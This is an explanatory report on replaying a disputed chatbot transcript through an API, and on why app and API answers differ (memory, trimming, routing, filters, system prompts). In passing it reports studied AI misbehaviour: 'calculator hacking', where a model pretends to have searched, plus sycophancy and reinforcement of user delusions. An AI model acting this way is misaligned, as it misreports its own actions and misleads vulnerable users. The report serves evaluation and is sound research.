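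The Brooks test is good evidence that even a short stretch of another chatbot's replies can lead a model to respond in the same way. It can't show that Claude or Gemini would have reached that point if Brooks had been talking to them from the first message. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and a firm answer to any of those requests might have changed the rest of the conversation.

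The same method would not suit the tenant's case, because a twenty-message excerpt ending at turn 30 would leave out the rent advice.

### Replays of ordinary conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI uses fixed-history replay to predict how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user message and had a candidate model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use after release. Their data came to about 1.3 million conversations. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to an estimate of about 15 or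 7 in 100,000.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4. Since both the model and the replies in the history were the same, a gap between the replay and real use pointed to the replay set-up. The set-up was the main source of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that they generated the replies through different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed the problem. If OpenAI's replays had such large errors with its own model and records, a sceptic using a public API should expect some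 unexplained gaps too.

Using another model's earlier replies mattered less than the set-up. The researchers estimated that a perfect set-up would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold, even with earlier replies written by GPT-5.2. This seems to conflict with TurnFlow, where swapping models' material often reversed the verdict. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and TurnFlow deliberately used pairs of models that had reached opposite verdicts.

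Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a much larger mismatch. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, and had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use. Since that habit was new in GPT-5.1, it is unlikely to have copied it from the old replies. A model's own habits can therefore appear even when another model wrote the earlier replies. However, about two-thirds of these conversations had no more than two user messages, so the newer models had few earlier replies to imitate.

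All these rates are averages over many conversations. A 10 percent rate could mean that every conversation has a one-in-ten chance of producing the behaviour, or that a tenth of them produce it every time. To learn about the tenant's conversation, the sceptic has to replay that conversation repeatedly. OpenAI's studies also cover only one new reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues report that early attempts to simulate several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates, but they were predicting overall rates and did not need any particular conversation to follow its original course.

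### Reasoning that the transcript leaves out

A reasoning model may have written several paragraphs of hidden reasoning before it recommended withholding rent, perhaps including a note that the landlord had already missed a repair deadline. No replay can include this reasoning. The omission matters only if the app kept the reasoning in the model's context for the original turn 30, and the tenant can't tell whether it did.

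Two replies in the study by Nicholls and colleagues indicate how much such text can contain. Claude's reasoning mode was off, but some of its working apparently leaked into the visible answers by mistake. In one reply, Claude listed Lee's possible vulnerabilities, criticised the replies it had inherited and weighed how to change course without making the crisis worse. A user would normally see only the resulting reply.

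Missing reasoning also makes a reply harder to judge. When Williams and colleagues hid the candidate model's reasoning from the grader in a WildChat test, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this could be due to chance. The effect was stronger for some behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled when the grader had to decide whether a model was concealing its uncertainty. However, these tests only measure the effect on grading, so they don't show how much the next reply changes when earlier reasoning is missing from the history.

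The sceptic shouldn't fill the gap with invented reasoning, because that would add more text of doubtful origin to a test that already depends on such text.

### Replaying from several cut points

A single replay at turn 30 can show that the supplied history leads to a denial, but not which part of the history causes it. The sceptic can narrow this down by ending the history at several earlier points and asking the same question after each.

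1. Choose a final question that makes sense at every cut, such as "Did you recommend withholding rent?" Nicholls and colleagues had to reserve four of their sixteen test messages for the full history because the messages assumed the whole story.
2. Start every history at turn 1, and end it after turns 3, 4, 10, 20 and 29. The cut after turn 3 is a control, because the model has not yet given the advice and a denial is correct.
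3. Run each version 50 times at ordinary settings, and count the denials by a rule fixed beforehand.
4. Where the count jumps between two cuts, add another cut halfway and repeat.

Invented results might look like this:

| History supplied | Denials in 50 replies |
|---|---|
| Turns 1–3 (no advice yet) | 46 |
| Turns 1–4 | 0 |
| Turns 1–10 | 1 |
| Turns 1–20 | 17 |
| Turns 1–29 | 19 |

The jump from 1 to 17 is far too large to be chance, so something in turns 11 to 20 makes the model deny its advice. At most four more cuts would narrow it down to a single turn. The difference between 17 and 19 is too small to be meaningful at this sample size, and even zero denials in 50 replies would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

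Length alone could also be the cause, because each later cut adds both length and new content. The Lee experiment has the same weakness, since its longer history was also more delusional. The sceptic can test this by replacing turns 11 to 20 with an equally long exchange about something unrelated. If the denials disappear, the content of those turns matters.

Cutting the conversation only near its end is not enough, because behaviour doesn't always build up steadily. Claude's average safety score in the Lee conversation rose from 1.96 with no history to 2.79 with 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 with all 116.

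Suppose the search ends at turn 14, where the chatbot writes that it has "only suggested sending letters". The sceptic should cut the history just before that reply and have the model write it 50 times. If similar statements come up regularly, the turn is at least plausible. If none appears, the match at turn 30 depends on a passage that the replay did not produce, and the dispute is now about turn 14. The passage might be forged, or the app might have supplied something that the transcript doesn't show.

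The search may also end at one of the tenant's own messages. If turn 14 begins with "So you never mentioned rent, right?" and the chatbot agrees, the whole transcript may be genuine, but the tenant prompted the denial.

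## What the chatbot app adds to the request

Cutting a transcript at different turns can locate a cause only if the transcript contains it. A bare API call contains only what the sceptic puts into it, while the app builds a larger request around the message the tenant sends. The app puts instructions at the front, may add facts about the tenant or shorten the earlier conversation, and chooses a model. It may also check the reply before showing it.

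Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide the route from typed message to displayed reply into nine layers. When they compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the matching APIs, they turned off visible personalisation and most tools, then tested whether other API settings would reproduce the apps' behaviour. They could not control the serving software, the exact model weights, or any trial of new features to which a provider might have assigned their accounts. They did choose their own settings before they began, but the sceptic has to work out the tenant's settings after the conversation.

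### Instructions before the first message

The system prompt comes first in the context. It can set the chatbot's tone, give the date, describe the available tools and set rules for sensitive subjects. Pu and colleagues left it blank in their API requests when comparing the API with ChatGPT. If the tenant's app had a rule against giving legal advice, that rule could have made a denial at turn 30 more likely, and the chatbot would acknowledge the advice more readily in a replay without it. Kirgis and colleagues add that an app's rules may adapt to the user's tone, so an angry question and a polite one could get different answers.

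Users can add custom instructions, which act as standing guidance for the chatbot. OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, also lists a choice of personality, controls for warmth, enthusiasm and formatting, and age prediction, which affects whether teen protections apply. In the API, the sceptic can only imitate these settings by describing them in a system prompt, probably in different words from the app's.

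A tenant whose custom instructions ask for short, confident answers may get a flat "I never said that" where the default settings would have produced a more hesitant reply. A dishonest tenant could also easily add the instruction "Deny that you ever recommended withholding rent." The app could then produce a real denial, and nothing in the thirty turns would explain it.

### Memory, files and search results

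OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of personal context, depending on the user's plan and region. A saved memory is a detail that ChatGPT stored because the user asked it to or because it seemed useful. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when relevant context seems likely to help, so the replies at turns 4 and 30 could have drawn on different memories.

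Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, described one version of the mechanism in May 2025. An investigation by Johann Rehberger indicated that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of old conversations and inserted it into the context of each new chat, rather than searching them for relevant passages as Willison had guessed. OpenAI now describes a summary that it updates continually, so even the tenant may be unable to recover the version in use on the day of the disputed conversation.

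An API replay leaves out what the app adds to the request. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend urgent care for a blood clot in the lung. If the app supplied that identity from memory, resending only the user's messages could not test the allegation.

OpenAI says that in a shared ChatGPT project, the chatbot can also draw on the group's chats, uploaded files and custom instructions. If the tenant shares a project with two flatmates, the flatmates' conversations about the boiler may influence the reply.

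Turning memory off removes most of this, but OpenAI still allows limited use of safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. This exception is unlikely to matter in a rent dispute, but it could matter a great deal if the disputed conversation was with someone in crisis.

A copied transcript may show that the tenant uploaded "lease.pdf" without showing what the app extracted from it. The sceptic can attach the same file to an API request, but different software may convert it into model input. If the model received a clause on repairs in the original conversation but not in the replay, its advice at turn 4 could change.

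Web search adds material that depends on when the request is made. The tenant's app may have found a page that recommended withholding rent, while an API call with no search tool relies on what the model learned in training. Turning on search in the API helps only partly. When Pu and colleagues repeated a question within the same access mode, the answers shared, on average, only about 17 to 18 percent of their cited webpages. Wang and colleagues could not turn search off in the Gemini app, so they began each prompt with a request not to search.

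Personal details can enter through the search query as well. ChatGPT may use a remembered location to refine the query, and the rules on withholding rent vary by place. A tenant whose location is stored in the app and a sceptic who sends the same words without a location could therefore get different advice. A missing date can also change the answer. A model called through the API has no clock, so its answer on whether a repair deadline of 1 March has passed is a guess unless the request or a tool supplies the date.

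### Conversations that no longer fit

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can work with at once. Both sides of the conversation count toward this limit. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, when the limit is reached, ChatGPT shows a notice that the context window or chat memory is full, and the user may be able to continue in a new chat that begins with a summary. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction or the user's exact wording. The old messages stay readable in the original chat.

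If this happened after turn 22, the tenant would have two chats. She could paste them into one document and, without meaning to mislead anyone, publish what looks like a single thirty-turn conversation. The model that wrote turn 30 would have received the last few turns and a summary of the rest.

Some other apps shorten the history without starting a new chat. The coding assistant Amazon Q Developer replaces the detailed history in the model's context with a summary of key points, questions and decisions, according to AWS's *Chat history compaction in Amazon Q Developer*. The user can still see the complete conversation. TypingMind, an app for chatting with various models, used to delete some older messages when a conversation reached the limit. It now keeps a summary of the messages it removes, according to its *Improved window rolling context + Context Summaries*.

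Users can sometimes see that the app has summarised messages. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a university chat service that lets users set when summarising begins and display an overlay that marks the affected messages. A copy of the text alone would not include those marks.

An API replay of the published transcript normally sends every turn in full. Before the tenant blames trimming, someone should check whether the original conversation was long enough to need it. If each question and answer together average 450 tokens, thirty turns take 13,500. OpenAI has given the context window of GPT-5.5 Instant in its Enterprise service as about 128,000 tokens. Anthropic gives windows of 200,000 to 1 million tokens for paid Claude plans, with some space reserved for the reply. The tenant's conversation would fill about a tenth of the smallest of these windows.

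A pasted lease, photographs, search results or hidden reasoning could take up much more of the context window. The window may also be smaller than the sceptic assumes. Anthropic's *How large is Claude’s context window?* explains that its size can vary with demand on the free plan, so a conversation that fits in the morning might not fit in the evening. An app could also shorten histories early to save money. A token count of the visible text therefore gives only the minimum number of tokens used, but a very low count still makes it less likely that the app trimmed the conversation.

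### Which model answers

An API request names one model, but an app may use several in the same conversation. ChatGPT Enterprise has offered an Auto setting, which OpenAI describes as switching between Instant, for immediate answers, and Thinking, for more thorough ones. The software that decides which model answers each message is called a router.

Usage limits can also make the app switch models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that the app may continue with another available model after a user reaches a limit on Thinking. On the 200-dollar Pro plan, the app automatically moves users to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they exhaust their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance. If such a limit switched the tenant's model at turn 20, the denial at turn 30 came from a different model than the recommendation, and a sceptic who replayed both turns on one model would miss the switch.

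The model name shown in the app may not identify which model to request through the API. When a user selects GPT-6 in ChatGPT, GPT-6 Sol answers at most thinking levels, but GPT-6 Astra answers at the Pro level. OpenAI has offered API models meant to match ChatGPT more closely. Kirgis and colleagues used two of them, chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, and still found differences from the app.

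The app can also switch modes when the subject changes. Health in ChatGPT, a mode with health-specific training and optional access to medical records, starts automatically when the app detects a personal health question. Pu and colleagues selected it manually for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. If the tenant mentions that the cold flat has made her asthma worse, the app might handle that message differently from her messages about the boiler.

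### What happens to a reply before someone copies it

Some safeguards are trained into the model and remain when a developer calls it through the API. Others run outside the model. OpenAI says that real-time checks for GPT-5.6 may lead to a refusal or further checks for some higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests. It says these safeguards occasionally affect legitimate requests. Kirgis and colleagues mention moderation filters as a possible difference between apps and APIs.

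If a filter replaces a reply with a stock refusal, the transcript attributes words to the model that it did not write. The sceptic could replay the history hundreds of times and never get that refusal, because the API returns the model's own answer or applies a different check. This explanation is far-fetched for a denial about rent, but more plausible when the dispute involves weapons, self-harm or hacking.

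The display can add or delay text. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, ChatGPT showed a short preamble above the final answer, but the copy button copied only the answer, so Pu and colleagues had to select the full text by hand. In GPT-6 chats, a response may begin while the model is still thinking and add more detail later. A screenshot taken too early might show "I didn't recommend that" and miss a correction two lines later.

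Chatbot apps commonly let users edit an earlier message or regenerate a reply, which creates branches in the conversation. The discarded version may remain available behind a small arrow, but the model's context normally contains only the branch on display. An API request is a single list of messages and does not include the alternatives.

Regeneration lets a tenant choose among replies. If the model denies the advice 5 percent of the time, twenty attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.95^20). A transcript that shows only the selected reply makes a rare reply look like the app's first answer.

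Editing a message can create an unintended contradiction. Suppose the tenant read the rent advice, went back to reword her fourth message, and received an answer about letters instead. At turn 30 the chatbot correctly denies having recommended withholding rent, because the recommendation is on the abandoned branch. The tenant remembers reading it and may have a genuine screenshot. If she assembles her transcript from screenshots taken at different times, turn 4 and turn 30 could come from different branches.

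### What an outsider can recover

The tenant can supply more than a screenshot, but each kind of evidence leaves part of the original context unknown.

| Evidence | What it can supply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The displayed words and sometimes a model label | Text outside the frame, instructions, memory and other branches |
| Shared link from a personal ChatGPT account | The conversation, or one reply, as it stood when the user created or updated the link | Memory sources and any later messages |
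| ChatGPT data export | The user's own copy of the account data, including identifiers that connect shared links to conversations | Independent proof that nobody has edited the file |
| System prompt published by the provider | General instructions for a particular app and model | The user's memory, files and settings |
| System prompt circulated by others | An approximation of the app's instructions | Possibly recent changes or whole passages |

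OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents shared links as a replacement for screenshots, and in a dispute they are much better evidence. Anyone can alter the text on a web page before taking a screenshot, whereas OpenAI hosts the shared conversation. A sceptic should still check that the link covers the whole conversation, because a user can share a single response, as OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains. A shared response that reads "I never recommended that" proves little if the user had just told the chatbot to repeat that sentence.

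A link to the full conversation can still omit the cause of a denial. OpenAI's list of what a shared conversation can contain includes conversation history, images and uploaded files, but not custom instructions. Only eligible members of a business or school workspace can open links shared from it.

The recipient of a shared conversation can continue it in a private copy, so the sceptic gets a fixed history inside the app without pasting the chatbot's messages into an API request. But the new conversation belongs to the sceptic's account, so it probably uses the sceptic's settings rather than the tenant's. It also starts after turn 30, with the disputed denial already in the history. A link created before the tenant asked the disputed question would be more useful. The sceptic should save any link promptly, because it stops working if the tenant deletes the conversation.

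The best available evidence of what memory contributed is the list of sources that may appear below a reply. It can identify a past chat, saved memory, file or email that the app used. The shared link doesn't include this list, so the tenant should record it separately and soon. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor, so an empty list doesn't prove that the app used no personal context.

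System prompts are easier to find than personal context. Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for its Claude apps, and users share texts that they say are other providers' prompts. Wang and colleagues found publicly available prompts for five of the seven systems they tested, but warned that the texts may be incomplete or out of date. Adding these prompts to API requests did not reliably reproduce the apps' answers. The sceptic should at least use a prompt from the time of the conversation and keep the result separate from replays without it.

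Retyping the messages into the app avoids having to guess the system prompt, but automating this may break OpenAI's terms, which prohibit automatic or programmatic data extraction. If the tenant retypes them, the app's memory may by then include the dispute itself. Before starting a temporary chat, the tenant can choose to let it use existing memories without creating new ones, but this does not restore the memories as they were on the day of the original conversation.

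### The same thirty turns with more or less context

In the sceptic's original replay, the model had turn 4 in its context and acknowledged the advice. But suppose the tenant had pasted a very long lease at turn 9, and the app later reduced the first twelve turns to this summary: "The tenant has a broken boiler. We discussed letters to the landlord and deadlines for repairs." The tenant can still scroll up and see the recommendation at turn 4, but it is no longer in the model's context, so the model would naturally deny having made it. The replay gave the model more of the conversation than the app did, so the model's acknowledgement in the replay is weak evidence about whether the tenant is honest.

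Even if a summary mentions rent, it can lead the model to deny having suggested withholding it. For example, "The tenant is considering withholding rent" omits that the chatbot suggested the idea. Based on this summary, the model might reply at turn 30, "You raised that idea. I didn't recommend it," which contradicts the full transcript.

How seriously to take this explanation depends on how likely it is that the app shortened the history. Say the model denies the advice in 2 percent of replies with turn 4 in context and 95 percent when all trace of the advice has gone. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the app dropped the advice, the overall chance of a denial is

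0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.113

or about 11 percent. Shortened histories account for 84 percent of those denials, and replaying the full transcript would only reveal the 2 percent rate. For a short conversation with no attachments, the chance of trimming might be one in a thousand. In that case shortened histories would account for less than 5 percent of denials, and the tenant would need some other explanation. These figures are invented, but they show why the sceptic should check the length of the conversation before interpreting the replay.

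The tenant can check for trimming by asking in the original chat about other details from the first few turns, such as the make of the boiler. If the chatbot can't give those details either, trimming becomes more plausible. The test isn't conclusive, because the app might have shortened the history only after turn 30. A correct answer could also come from a summary that included the boiler's make but left out the rent advice.

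Missing memory creates the opposite problem, a replay that contains less than the original request. The app may have sent all thirty turns along with a memory saved from another chat: "The landlord can read this account. Do not admit to discussing rent." The original model could deny giving the advice because of that memory, while the API model, which never received it, acknowledges the advice. The sceptic would get the same result as in the trimming case.

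Missing context can also turn a true acknowledgement into a denial. Another tenant opens a new chat and asks what the chatbot advised last week. The app, which has access to past chats, replies, "I recommended withholding rent." The sceptic sends the same question through the API and gets "I have no record of giving you that advice." Both replies can be accurate, since only the app had access to the earlier conversation.

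If either tenant publishes the relevant memory or past chat, the sceptic can add it to the API request and ask the question again. A changed answer would show that the material can influence the model this way, but an unchanged one would be weaker evidence against such influence, because the app may have summarised the material differently or put it elsewhere in the context.

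## Measured differences between app and API answers

Outsiders can't see most of what an app adds to a request, but they can measure the combined effect by giving the app and the API the same material and comparing the answers. None of the teams that have done this tested whether a chatbot denies its own earlier advice, so the sceptic can't use their results to estimate how often the tenant's app would have produced the turn-30 denial. The teams measured how much the app and the API differ in other behaviour, some of it fairly similar to the behaviour in dispute.

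### Twenty-turn conversations with ChatGPT

Kirgis and colleagues come closest to the tenant's situation because they compared whole conversations. They took 14 opening messages, most of them about conspiracies or written as if by someone entering a manic episode, and ran each for 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, testing both models in the app and through the API. This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 chatbot replies. Kimi K2, an open model, simulated a trusting user willing to be led.

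Two research assistants marked every instance of eight behaviours in each reply and rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3. Four were negative (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four were positive (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject and referring the user to help). One reply can contain many instances, so the scores can go well above 3. The table gives average points per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

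| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, app | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-5, app | ChatGPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |
| All positive behaviours | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.07) | 3.22 (0.66) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 3.57 (0.71) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.06 (0.25) | 1.02 (0.40) |
| Flattery | 1.66 (0.25) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.77 (0.26) |
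| Referral to help | 0.81 (0.37) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.27) | 1.50 (0.44) |

The standard error estimates how much an average would vary between samples of conversations. If the conversations are treated as independent, the 5.3-point gap in ChatGPT-4o's negative behaviour is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. For ChatGPT-5, the gap is 0.31 points, less than half its standard error, so the data don't show a difference between the app and the API. ChatGPT-5's positive behaviour looks better through the API, but that gap is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

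An API replay of a disputed ChatGPT-4o conversation would therefore tend to reproduce bad behaviour too easily. Even if the sceptic saw the API encourage a delusion, the app might have been much less likely to do so.

Part of the ChatGPT-4o gap may come from the app switching models. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that the API did the same. The app's ChatGPT-4o scores fall between those of GPT-4o and GPT-5, as they would if both models had contributed answers. The pattern by subject also fits, since ChatGPT-4o's positive behaviour in the app outweighed its negative behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. However, a rule in the system prompt about users in crisis could have had the same effect.

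The gap also changed within a conversation. ChatGPT-4o initially reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API than in the app, but the app caught up by about turn 15. One research assistant noted that in the app the model recommended professional help during the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7. If other long conversations followed this pattern, an API replay of turn 30 would be more faithful than a replay of turn 4. The evidence for this is limited, since it comes from 14 conversations per set-up, none longer than 20 turns, and ChatGPT-5 showed no such convergence.

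The graders' agreement also varied by behaviour, with a correlation between their scores of 0.68 for referrals to help but only 0.09 for harmful advice. The most striking result was that, with ChatGPT-4o, the app referred users to help about 40 times as often as the API. This result concerns the behaviour the graders judged most consistently, but the multiple is unstable because the API figure is so close to zero. The overall pattern was the same whichever human grader the researchers used, and when GPT-5 did the grading.

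All the app conversations took place in temporary chats, so memory could not influence them as it could an ordinary user's. The API requests went through OpenRouter instead of directly to OpenAI, and the ChatGPT-5 API had changed since an earlier test in August.

### The same test questions in both places

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test, but with benchmark questions instead of realistic conversations. Between March and May 2026 they put questions from nine benchmarks, which are standard test sets with fixed scoring, to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran every question five times in the app and five times through the API. Their software waited until all the parallel sessions were ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so that a model update could not affect only the app or only the API. It typed the questions into the apps because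 one app turned long pasted text into a file attachment. A sceptic who pastes the tenant's messages into an app could have the same problem.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the app, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. The gap varied widely between tasks. It was 0.3 points on a set of school science questions and 11.9 on a test of moral sycophancy. Without the sycophancy test, the average gap over the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points.

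The sycophancy test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post has a rewritten version in which the poster is at fault. A model that sides with the poster both times counts as sycophantic, since it seems to agree with whoever is asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided doing so in 72.6 percent of pairs through the API but only 44.2 percent in the app. Six of the seven systems were more sycophantic in the app. GPT-5.3 Instant was slightly less sycophantic there, though that difference could be due to chance.

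GPT-5.4 Thinking had the largest gap on an ordinary reasoning task. On WinoGrande, where the model must identify what a blank in a sentence refers to, it scored 94 percent through the API and 75 percent in the app. The gap varied widely across the five trials, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. It therefore looks more like the result of something that changed from one trial to the next than a steady penalty for using the app.

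Wang and colleagues measured consistency by calculating how often two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong. This happened in 96.9 percent of API pairs and 94.8 percent of app pairs, so disagreement was about two-thirds more common in the apps (5.2 percent against 3.1 percent). An API replay may therefore make a chatbot seem more consistent than it is in the app. The difference was much larger for ChatGPT (5.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Thinking) than for Claude (0.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6).

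The researchers also used the API to compare GPT-5.3 Instant with a version of GPT-5.4 that had reasoning turned off. They differed by 4.5 points on average, ignoring direction. The gap between the app and the API for GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 5.0 points, so a sceptic who sees a difference of this size can't conclude that the tenant named the wrong model.

These were single questions, mostly multiple-choice, and all the accounts were on paid plans. The results don't show whether the gap grows or shrinks over thirty turns.

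### Trying to make the API imitate the app

If the right settings could close the gap between app and API answers, the sceptic would only need to find them. Wang and colleagues tried adding circulated system prompts, which they had for five of the seven systems.

The prompts brought consistency close to the apps' level. Agreement between repeated API runs fell from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, against 94.8 percent in the apps, and the remaining difference could be chance. The accuracy gap between the API and the apps showed no meaningful improvement, averaging 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them, regardless of which scored higher. The researchers' results for individual systems and benchmarks also show no meaningful improvement, but they give smaller averages, about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, so the researchers presumably calculated the published averages differently.

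The sycophancy test shows why. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model did not side with the poster both times.

| System | API, no system prompt | API, circulated prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

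The circulated prompt brought the API within about two points of the app for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but overshot by 11 points for Gemini. It made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet, and it moved Claude Opus and GPT-5.3 Instant further from their apps. The gap was even larger on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91 percent in the app and 88 percent through the bare API, but only 63 percent with the prompt.

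So the match in consistency doesn't mean that the prompts recreated the apps, because a prompt can make a model less consistent by the right amount while changing its answers to the wrong questions. The apps' real prompts might do better than the circulated copies, but the sceptic can't tell a good copy from a bad one without testing it against the app.

Sampling settings had even less effect. The researchers tested four models on two benchmarks, using temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 and top-p values of 0.9 and 0.95. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the largest range was 1.6 points. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight combinations, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points.

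This is good evidence that an unknown temperature does not explain the accuracy gap on those two benchmarks, but temperature could still matter in the tenant's case. When one answer to a multiple-choice question is much more probable than the others, a model will give that answer at most settings, whereas the opening of a disputed reply may depend on a choice between almost equally probable words. The researchers also changed only one setting at a time and did not vary the settings on the sycophancy test or WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest.

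### Which explanations the checks weaken

The design ruled out several explanations for the gap, including attachments, personal memory and custom instructions. The circulated prompts and the sampling tests make two others less likely but don't rule them out. Outsiders can't directly examine the remaining possibilities, which are hidden instructions missing from the circulated texts, filters that act on a finished reply, the serving software, and different model versions in the app and the API.

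Wang and colleagues also checked whether some accounts got better answers than others. Three accounts per provider answered the same 200 questions about social stereotypes, three times each. Accuracy varied by little more than a percentage point among the Claude accounts and among the Gemini accounts. The three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent. That spread could be chance, but it is about as large as the average gap between apps and APIs, so the check can't rule out a modest account effect on ChatGPT. Time of day explained almost none of the variation in any system.

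The paper contradicts itself on a point that matters for replay. The main text says that every question had a fresh chat, but an appendix says that the 200 stereotype questions ran one after another in a single session, so later ones arrived with conversation history. To check whether this affected the scores, the researchers repeated the set with a new chat for each question. Claude Haiku's score fell from 84.0 to 83.1 percent, and ChatGPT Instant's from 93.9 to 93.7 percent. The earlier questions evidently had little effect on these scores, and Claude Haiku remained well below its API score of 88.8 percent.

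### How much two answers from the same app differ

Even a large difference between one app answer and one API answer may not show that the app and API behave differently, because two app answers to the same question also differ. To account for this, Pu and colleagues submitted each of 50 patient-written health questions three times in the app and three times through the API, for both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. They then checked whether an app answer resembled an API answer less than it resembled another app answer.

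Their measure of resemblance, Jaccard overlap, is the number of items two answers share divided by the number of different items in both together. If each answer cites six webpages and they have one in common, there are eleven different pages, and the overlap is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Three runs on the app and three on the API give nine pairs with one answer from each. They also give three pairs within the app and three within the API, which provide a baseline for run-to-run variation. If the API were just another way to reach the same system, all these pairs should overlap equally on average.

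| What the answers have in common | App against API | Repeated runs | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webpages cited, GPT-5.4 | 10.9% | 17.5% | 62% |
| Websites cited, GPT-5.4 | 29.8% | 38.9% | 77% |
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.3 | 61.5% | 65.3% | 94% |
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 61.9% | 95% |
| Levels of care, GPT-5.3 | 66.4% | 69.6% | 95% |
| Levels of care, GPT-5.4 | 71.4% | 74.0% | 96% |

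Clinical concepts are the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that an answer adds to what the patient wrote. These concepts overlapped by 61.5 percent between the app and the API, and by 65.3 percent between two runs through the same interface. Switching between the app and the API therefore added very little difference, though the 61.5 percent figure alone would suggest that they gave substantially different medical information. For levels of care, such as self-care or a visit to the emergency department, the extra difference could be due to chance.

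Two runs through the same interface had few cited pages in common, and the overlap was more than a third smaller when one run used the app and the other used the API. So if the tenant's chatbot cited a housing charity and the replay cites a law firm, the sceptic learns almost nothing about whether the transcript is genuine.

The yardstick has a weakness when the behaviour is a simple yes or no, such as a denial. Suppose the app denies the advice with probability a and the API with probability b. Two app replies agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and two API replies with b² + (1 − b)². An app reply and an API reply agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Subtracting this from the average of the two within-side figures leaves

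(a − b)²

If the app denies the advice 30 percent of the time and the API 10 percent, two answers from the same side agree 70 percent of the time on average, and an app answer agrees with an API answer 66 percent of the time. The denial rates differ by 20 points, but agreement falls by only four. This calculation doesn't apply directly to overlapping lists of medical concepts, but it is a reason not to treat a small loss of overlap as proof of a small difference in behaviour. For the turn-30 denial, the sceptic should compare the app's denial rate directly with the API's.

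Some behaviours need more repeated tests than others. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models psychological questionnaires through APIs at several temperatures. Scores for personality traits were very stable, while those for depression and anxiety varied much more. To test whether models adapt to their users, the researchers also had 15 people who regularly used chatbot apps put the questionnaires to those chatbots. Each account had its own history, so any difference from the API answers would combine the effects of the app and the user.

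### Tone that reverses between versions

Pu and colleagues found the clearest differences in how answers were written. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words in the app and 268 through the API. More than a third of the app's answers contained an emoji, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the API's. A request for more information from the user appeared in 76 percent of the app's answers and 54 percent of the API's.

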